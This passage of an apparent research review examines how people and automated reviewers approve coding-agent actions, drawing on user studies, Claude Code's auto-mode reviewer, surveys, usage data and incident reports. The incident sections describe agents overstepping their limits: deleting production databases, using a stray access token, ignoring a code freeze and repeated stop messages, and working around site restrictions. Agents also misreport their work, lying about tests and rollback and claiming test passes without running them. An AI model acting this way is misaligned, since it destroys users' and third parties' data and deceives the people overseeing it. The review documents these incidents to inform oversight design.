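| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the task that people or rules blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who answered every prompt. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of its required actions in all three groups.

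Most of the rules left the decision until the agent asked. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 let the agent go ahead. Of the 148 actions that went too far and still ran, people approved 133 when the agent asked, and the "go ahead" rules allowed the other 15.

"Ask me first" was often a sensible choice. A rule about spending covers both the ride the user needed and the lounge pass nobody had requested, so neither "go ahead" nor "never" would have been right for both. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions that went too far, but also 11 that the tasks required. In the private information category, however, both actions went beyond the task. Ten people chose "never" for that category, and 23 chose "ask me first".

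It's harder to explain why people with rules then approved so much. The most cautious among them had already ruled some actions out and never saw those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the people who did. But that isn't the whole explanation, because the agent read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people in the whole group (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the group that answered every prompt. Perhaps people who had just set up rules felt that the main protection was already in place, but Yan's data aren't enough to tell.

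Uneven recruitment also did not explain the weaker protection. Late in the study, Yan added people only to the rules group, but the result was similar among those who had joined earlier, just 16 of whom were in that group.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person who sees an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it has authorised the purchase, even though the original request didn't mention it. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport. So the study measures how often an agent's additions go through, which isn't quite how often people miss a danger. Still, participants with "ask me first" rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts about actions that they had said, before the day began, an agent should never take. The money and messages were imaginary, however, and people might guard their own more firmly.

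A working product also has to work out which rule applies to each action. Yan avoided this difficulty in the experiment by assigning actions to categories by hand. Yan built a program that used a model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Coding products usually match the text of a command instead, which is more predictable. However, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even a narrow rule, such as one that allows `npm test`, can let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't anticipate.

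### How the automated reviewer infers what the user authorised

Claude Code's auto mode still applies a person's rules first, but it sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything past the reviewer. Reading files and editing files inside the project normally need no review. Most other tool calls go to the reviewer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how it decides. Take the earlier example of "clean up old branches", in which the agent issued a command to delete matching branches on the remote server. The reviewer works through the following steps:

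1. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands.
2. It makes a quick decision, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it would allow the command, the command runs.
3. Otherwise it considers the same material again, this time reasoning about what the command would do and whether the user authorised it.
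4. It treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. Here the user asked for a clean-up of old branches, but the agent chose the server, the pattern and the deletion.
5. It blocks the command, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
6. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

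Removing the agent's explanations prevents it from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic left the explanations and results in, the reviewer caught less overreach. When the company removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the reviewer missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

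The drawback is that the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster and tries to cancel the job with the most similar name. The reviewer sees an identifier that the user never mentioned. It can't tell whether the agent found that identifier in a list or made it up, or whose job it identifies, so it should block the command.

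The reviewer checks each subagent's task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. This check matters because the subagent receives the task where a user's message would normally be, so anything in it looks like something the user requested. If the reviewer finds a problem in its final check of the subagent's actions, it only attaches a warning to the results. Anthropic described the handover check in March, but according to its current manual, versions before 2.1.178 didn't have it.

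Anthropic lists examples of actions that the reviewer blocked inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs in progress. After each block, the agent either found a safer approach or checked with the user.

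### How often the reviewer gets it wrong

Anthropic's March figures come from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, either because an employee refused the action or because someone flagged it later. Overreach that nobody noticed may be harder to detect.

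Some of the misses result from reducing interruptions. With the quick first decision alone, the reviewer would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second look removes nearly all of these false alarms but misses more overreaching actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but treated consent for one thing as consent for another. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. With "clean up old branches", the same mistake would be to accept the deletion of every matching branch on the server because deleting branches is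 a way of cleaning them up. The request is related to the action but doesn't cover its consequences. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The company has since made the rules more specific. A user who wants an agent to delete remote branches now has to name both the operation and its target. "Clean up old branches" isn't enough, but a request to delete two named branches from the server should be. The reviewer now also reads the project's file of lasting instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer. Auto mode blocks a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. The reviewer now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the 17% figure applies to an older system.

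More people now depend on these decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

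### Outside tests with vague requests

Two groups of outside researchers tested the reviewer on requests that left the limits unclear, and it did much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request made the user's aim clear, but not exactly which objects the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted set.

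Many of the actions never reached the reviewer, which was part of the problem. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 37% were edits to files inside the project, which skip review. When the usual command for a deletion wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the file that recorded what existed. Even among the actions it did see, the reviewer missed 70% of those that overreached and blocked 32% of those that were allowed.

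In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* repeated these tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and two other products. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted set (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Statistically, none was clearly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

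The reviewer's decisions also varied between attempts. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 Claude Code actions, the reviewer missed 10 the second time and 16 the third.

Whether these count as failures depends on what a reviewer could have known. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the agent includes a colleague's files. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer with the same information might well have approved many of them too. But under Anthropic's own principle, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised, and by that standard the reviewer should have blocked more of them.

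The researchers then added the missing rule to each request. For example, one rule allowed the agent to delete only files that were owned by the user, were in the development area and belonged to one project. The researchers submitted the same actions again, without running them.

| Automated reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
| :- | :- | :- |
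| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which can't easily be achieved by making a reviewer stricter or more lenient. A stronger model didn't help in the same way. For Codex and Qwen Code, it missed slightly more than the original model. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to do much better on Claude Code's actions only because it refused to answer the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, while the usual model blocked 23.

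These gains are probably close to the best case, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A real user may forget that the shared folder contains a colleague's files. Even with complete rules, Codex's reviewer approved some forbidden actions, because it rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules added, it rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because it considered the effect small or reversible. A user who wrote "only my own files" would presumably expect the agent to leave a colleague's files alone, even if it could restore them.

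### Bringing a person back for some actions

A user can combine the three approaches. In Claude Code, a rule can force a prompt for one kind of command, such as `git push`, while the reviewer handles the rest. The user then sees fewer prompts, and people seem to pay more attention when they have seen fewer. But the testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, so reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough on its own. The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that such a prompt should also include the user's original restriction and the relevant earlier steps.

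A user can also state a limit in the conversation. Suppose the person moving the customer table adds "use only the project's own login". Claude Code's reviewer treats such a limit as a reason to block an action, even if its usual rules would allow it. The limit stays in force until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for every decision, so if a summary of the conversation omits the limit, both the reviewer and the agent can lose it.

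For a lasting limit, Anthropic recommends forbidding the command with a rule that neither the reviewer nor a later request can override. To write that rule, the person moving the table would have to know beforehand which command the agent might use to log in with the backup job's credentials.

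## Usage records, interviews and surveys

Usage records show how often people refuse an agent's requests in their own work, but not how often they should have refused. Surveys and interviews show what people believe they are doing when they approve something, which can differ from what they do.

### What Claude Code users refuse

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. It concluded that people scrutinise plans more often and that many approve single commands by reflex.

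That may be true, but these percentages don't establish it. A 97% approval rate could come from a careful person who refuses the only 3 bad commands in 100, or from an inattentive person who notices and refuses only 3 of 20 bad ones.

OpenAI's records suggest that an approval rate this high could occur because most requests are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses Codex internally with an automated reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them (99%) and denied seven. Some of the 713 may have been unsafe, since the reviewer missed about a tenth of the overreaching actions in a test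 with artificial cases. But fatigue can't explain an automated reviewer's approvals, so the rate suggests that most requests are routine and that a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

The 39% also has several possible explanations. Some plans may have been bad. A person may also refuse a plan to get a revision, because Claude Code lets them tell the agent to keep planning. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts that as a rejection. If it does, someone who sends back two drafts and accepts the third has rejected two-thirds of the plans they saw. People also have more to disagree about in a plan than in a command that runs the tests.

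In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as readily as good ones. The high rejection rate in Claude Code is good evidence that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

### Rules and sessions without prompts

The 97% covers only the prompts that appeared, and many users have chosen to see fewer of them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unrestricted shell access, or only of those who had written rules, in which case about half did.

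Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

Approval requests can be frequent and trivial. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes a journalist's test of an agent in Microsoft's code editor with the default approval settings. The agent stopped for approval nine times in one run and 13 times in another, including each time it checked a word count. Two runs can't establish a typical rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a hypothetical rate of ten requests an hour would mean 200 decisions a week.

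The 97% approval rate comes only from people who still see prompts, so it may not show how those who switched prompts off would respond to them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm in sessions under manual approval and under auto mode. It used only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database.

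At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users in this comparison chose the mode themselves rather than being assigned one at random, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure, and then checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to manual review when the agent is reviewing a pull request for him. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts don't show how common the habit is. But if many people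 do the same, more serious harm would occur in manual sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good, because those sessions offer more chances to damage a live system.

Anthropic's percentages are also hard to compare because they cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The real numbers could equally make auto mode look better than the published percentages do. Flagging rates could differ if, for example, the pipeline also flags attempts that the automated reviewer blocks.

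Standing permissions may also have let some harmful actions in manual sessions run without a prompt, so it is unclear how many of them a person saw. The comparison therefore gives some support to auto mode over manual approval as people normally use it, but provides little evidence about how auto mode compares with a person who reads every command. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is better evidence on the reviewer itself, because the testers and the reviewer judged the same commands.

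### How approval changes with experience

People let Claude Code do more without asking as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work an agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

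Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but part of the change may be because people who reach 750 sessions were more willing to trust the product from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a setting they disliked. People who now start in auto mode may develop different habits.

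More interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action.

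Anthropic found a similar pattern among agents that other companies build on its models. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. The samples differ, and the researchers may also have counted questions differently.

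Users more often waited until the agent had finished before giving feedback. After about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, based on a model's classification of the messages. Such feedback works well for code that the agent can rewrite, but comes too late to stop a deletion or an email.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work in software how they understand agents, decide on permission requests and oversee the work. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about them. The researchers recruited volunteers through their contacts, social media and online forums, so people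 with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

| What practitioners reported | Share of 107 |
| :- | :- |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Pay more attention when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
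| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant full administrative access | 56.1% |

Although 70.1% of respondents reported paying close attention to permissions in general, fewer than half read the requests carefully, so some evidently regard a quick look as close attention. Time pressure matters too. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described generating the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it.

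Some interviewees also found that their decisions didn't control the agent as they expected. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and accessing the internet. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference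 that could be due to chance. A command can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code, so careful code review may not reveal it.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

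Most of Salerno's respondents said they pay more attention to risky work. But for six of the seven types of action in Wu's survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Both results can be true, because a developer may be more careful with a risky task than with a routine one, yet still less careful than someone in another job. An employer therefore can't assume that people who work on safety-critical systems will read prompts closely.

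In Wu's survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they had requested, 59% wanted a check-in when it departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

### Spot checks and what they miss

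The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched their agents work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers usually gave the agent small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, which made constant watching less necessary. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, but others "eyeballed" summaries and lists of changes, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology it was using.

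Several developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much such a check can miss, using an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. On average, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. A report has to leave out a great deal, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But some reports included claims that the log didn't support. In one, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files, not run them.

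In sessions where the agent stated a plan, it skipped an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The further it departed from the plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than the actual work. A developer who compares the report with the plan could therefore find that they match even when the agent did something else. The measurement is rough because it uses only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

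### Where stated habits and recorded behaviour disagree

Some survey answers only appear to contradict the usage records. In Salerno's survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, while in the records people interrupted only about 4% to 9% of turns. A person with a 5% chance of interrupting each turn would interrupt at least once in about 64% of 20-turn sessions. The 47.7% who say they read requests carefully could also be telling the truth, since a careful reader would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

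That claim is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's tester study, in which people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, so the study doesn't show that the survey respondents were wrong about themselves. Even so, the respondents' answers are only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

The sources differ most clearly on standing permissions. Most of Salerno's respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, yet Anthropic's records show that rules such as `Bash(python:*)` are common. Unless a sandbox or another restriction prevents it, a Python program can read any file the user's account can read, including files containing passwords. Someone with such a rule might sincerely refuse a request to open those files, but the rule lets the agent open them without asking.

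## Incident reports

When an agent's mistake becomes public, the reports can show which step nobody approved and which permission allowed the mistake. Usage statistics seldom include this detail. But the people who write these reports usually have a stake in who gets blamed. A customer who has lost data may blame a supplier, and the supplier may blame the customer's settings. Their accounts are most useful where they agree or where someone admits a mistake.

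### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, which held those businesses' live data. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

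1. On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.
2. It met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
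4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions.
5. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The production database was on it.

Crane had given the agent a task in staging. He doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it isn't clear whether a permission prompt appeared. He says the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands, such as a force-push, unless the user requests them. Its literal wording doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, but its purpose plainly does.

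Crane was at his computer at the time. He told Aquino (2026), for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he watched the incident unfold in nine seconds. He began to realise something was wrong when he got text messages about systems going down.

A permission prompt might have stopped the deletion, because the command contained the word `volumeDelete`, and a careful person would have wondered why fixing a login problem required deleting a volume. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held live data. Aquino adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production. Someone who believed the agent was working in staging could have looked up the name and still approved the request.

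The main dispute is over the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and environment, but that Crane's covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both sides therefore accept that the token allowed far more than the domain management Crane had approved, and the agent used it to delete his customers' records.

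### What PocketOS lost and recovered

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses, which had not approved anything the agent did, reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were still being charged for PocketOS although their accounts were missing from the restored database.

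More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirming that his team later restored the backups, 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps further backups off site, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Crane's first post therefore overstated the permanent loss, though he couldn't have known that when he wrote it.

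### What Railway changed

Railway's website already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but the API had no such delay. The website could also collect proposed changes and show them to a person before any took effect. The agent bypassed both protections by sending its request directly to the API. An agent might similarly get around a gate on one tool by using another.

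Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. In its changelog for 1 May, Railway (2026) explains that an overeager agent should no longer be able to wipe data with one request. Customers can't waive the delay. In the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a user who wanted to delete a volume learned in August that nobody could shorten the wait.

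Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an answer by text message or typing the volume's name. Typing the name would have been a weak check here, since both volumes had the same name. With a delay, nobody needs to be paying attention when the agent sends the request, but someone does need to notice the loss in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the customer has until 5 p.m. on Sunday to undo it. A delay on deleting volumes also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting rows in a database stored on a volume.

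Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a service that issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and provides a predefined set of tools. The service limits only what an agent can do through that connection. An agent could still find and use a token that someone had left on the computer for another purpose, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

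### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to the AI Incident Database, he had repeated this instruction several times. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been instructed to show all proposed changes before making them. It deleted the production database anyway. Ground News' *Replit CEO Apologizes, Rolls Out New Safeguards After AI Deletes Production Database* (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

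Lemkin had imposed a freeze, refusing all changes in advance and asking to see any that the agent wanted to make. If the agent had obeyed, this would have been stricter than most plan approval. But the freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent could still write to the live database while working on the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

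The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. IT Brew's account credits Replit's checkpoints for the recovery. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

The agent had also left an unreliable record of its work. According to NDTV, Lemkin complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and lied about its tests. His screenshots show what the agent told him, but the public accounts include no complete log of the commands it ran.

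Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. It also promised better rollback, a code freeze that the agent would respect, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risk to live code. Separating the databases is the most dependable of these changes because it protects live data even if the model ignores an instruction. A planning mode protects that data only if the software enforces the mode. Crane's post cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its Plan Mode. The user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

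### DataTalks.Club: a deletion that its owner let run

A person can also know that a destructive command is about to run and misunderstand what it will destroy. Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how this happened to him on 26 February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. Against the agent's advice, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran DataTalks.Club's course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

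Terraform's state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without that record, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and started rebuilding it. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to work out which ones were duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent instead replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform could cleanly remove what Terraform had created. He found this logical and let it run the command.

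The command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, and the file now listed the course platform. The agent destroyed the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. In his timeline, Grigorev calls this an "auto-approve" command, which means Terraform's usual confirmation prompt didn't appear either.

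Grigorev had approved removing duplicates, and the agent's announcement seemed to describe exactly that. It didn't mention the change of state file, which gave the same command a different effect. A saved Terraform plan would have listed the database among the objects to delete. Grigorev had caught the earlier mistake by looking at a list like that.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the agent to swap the files and Grigorev to let the command run. He takes the blame, writing that he removed the last safety layer when he delegated Terraform commands to the agent. This makes his account more convincing than one that blames a supplier.

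Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev now reviews every plan, runs the commands by hand and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud. As he points out, a command can switch that protection off, so it guards against accidents more than against an agent that would disable it to finish a task.

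### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her real inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without her approval, according to TechBriefly (2026). Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the incident.

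According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. The weeks of good behaviour had given her no warning because the small inbox had never filled the model's prompt. A trial on harmless data can miss problems that only appear at full size.

She noticed the deletions as they happened but couldn't stop them by message. Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept running commands, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she shut down its processes there.

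The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored three new messages. Perhaps the software held them back until the agent had finished what it was doing. The agent could delete emails throughout, even though its task at that stage was only to make suggestions. If Yue had given it permission to read but not delete, losing the instruction would not have harmed her inbox.

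### Amazon's disputed Kiro outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about the cause of an outage in December 2025. According to PC Gamer's summary of the newspaper's report, unnamed sources said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. One source said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

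Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. The newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also includes Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

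These explanations are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step that a badly configured role allows. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Neither account establishes whether Kiro asked for approval, so the incident is useful evidence about permissions but poor evidence about approval prompts. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

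### Actions on other people's websites

The person who starts an agent can't consent on behalf of everyone it affects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In some, it submitted a sensitive form or worked around a restriction on access to data. Several of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

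Anthropic considers the impact minimal. It withholds the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders then have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of the harm. The company notified the agencies and, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An employee who had approved every step of such a test could have accepted the risk to Anthropic, but not the risk to a police department.

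### Sorting the causes

The incidents have four kinds of cause, and most of them combine at least two.

| Incident | The agent sought no approval | The person approved something broader or different | The agent lost or disregarded an instruction | Its access went beyond what anyone had agreed to |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| PocketOS | Apparently | No sign of this | Disregarded the purpose of a safety rule | Yes, through the domain token |
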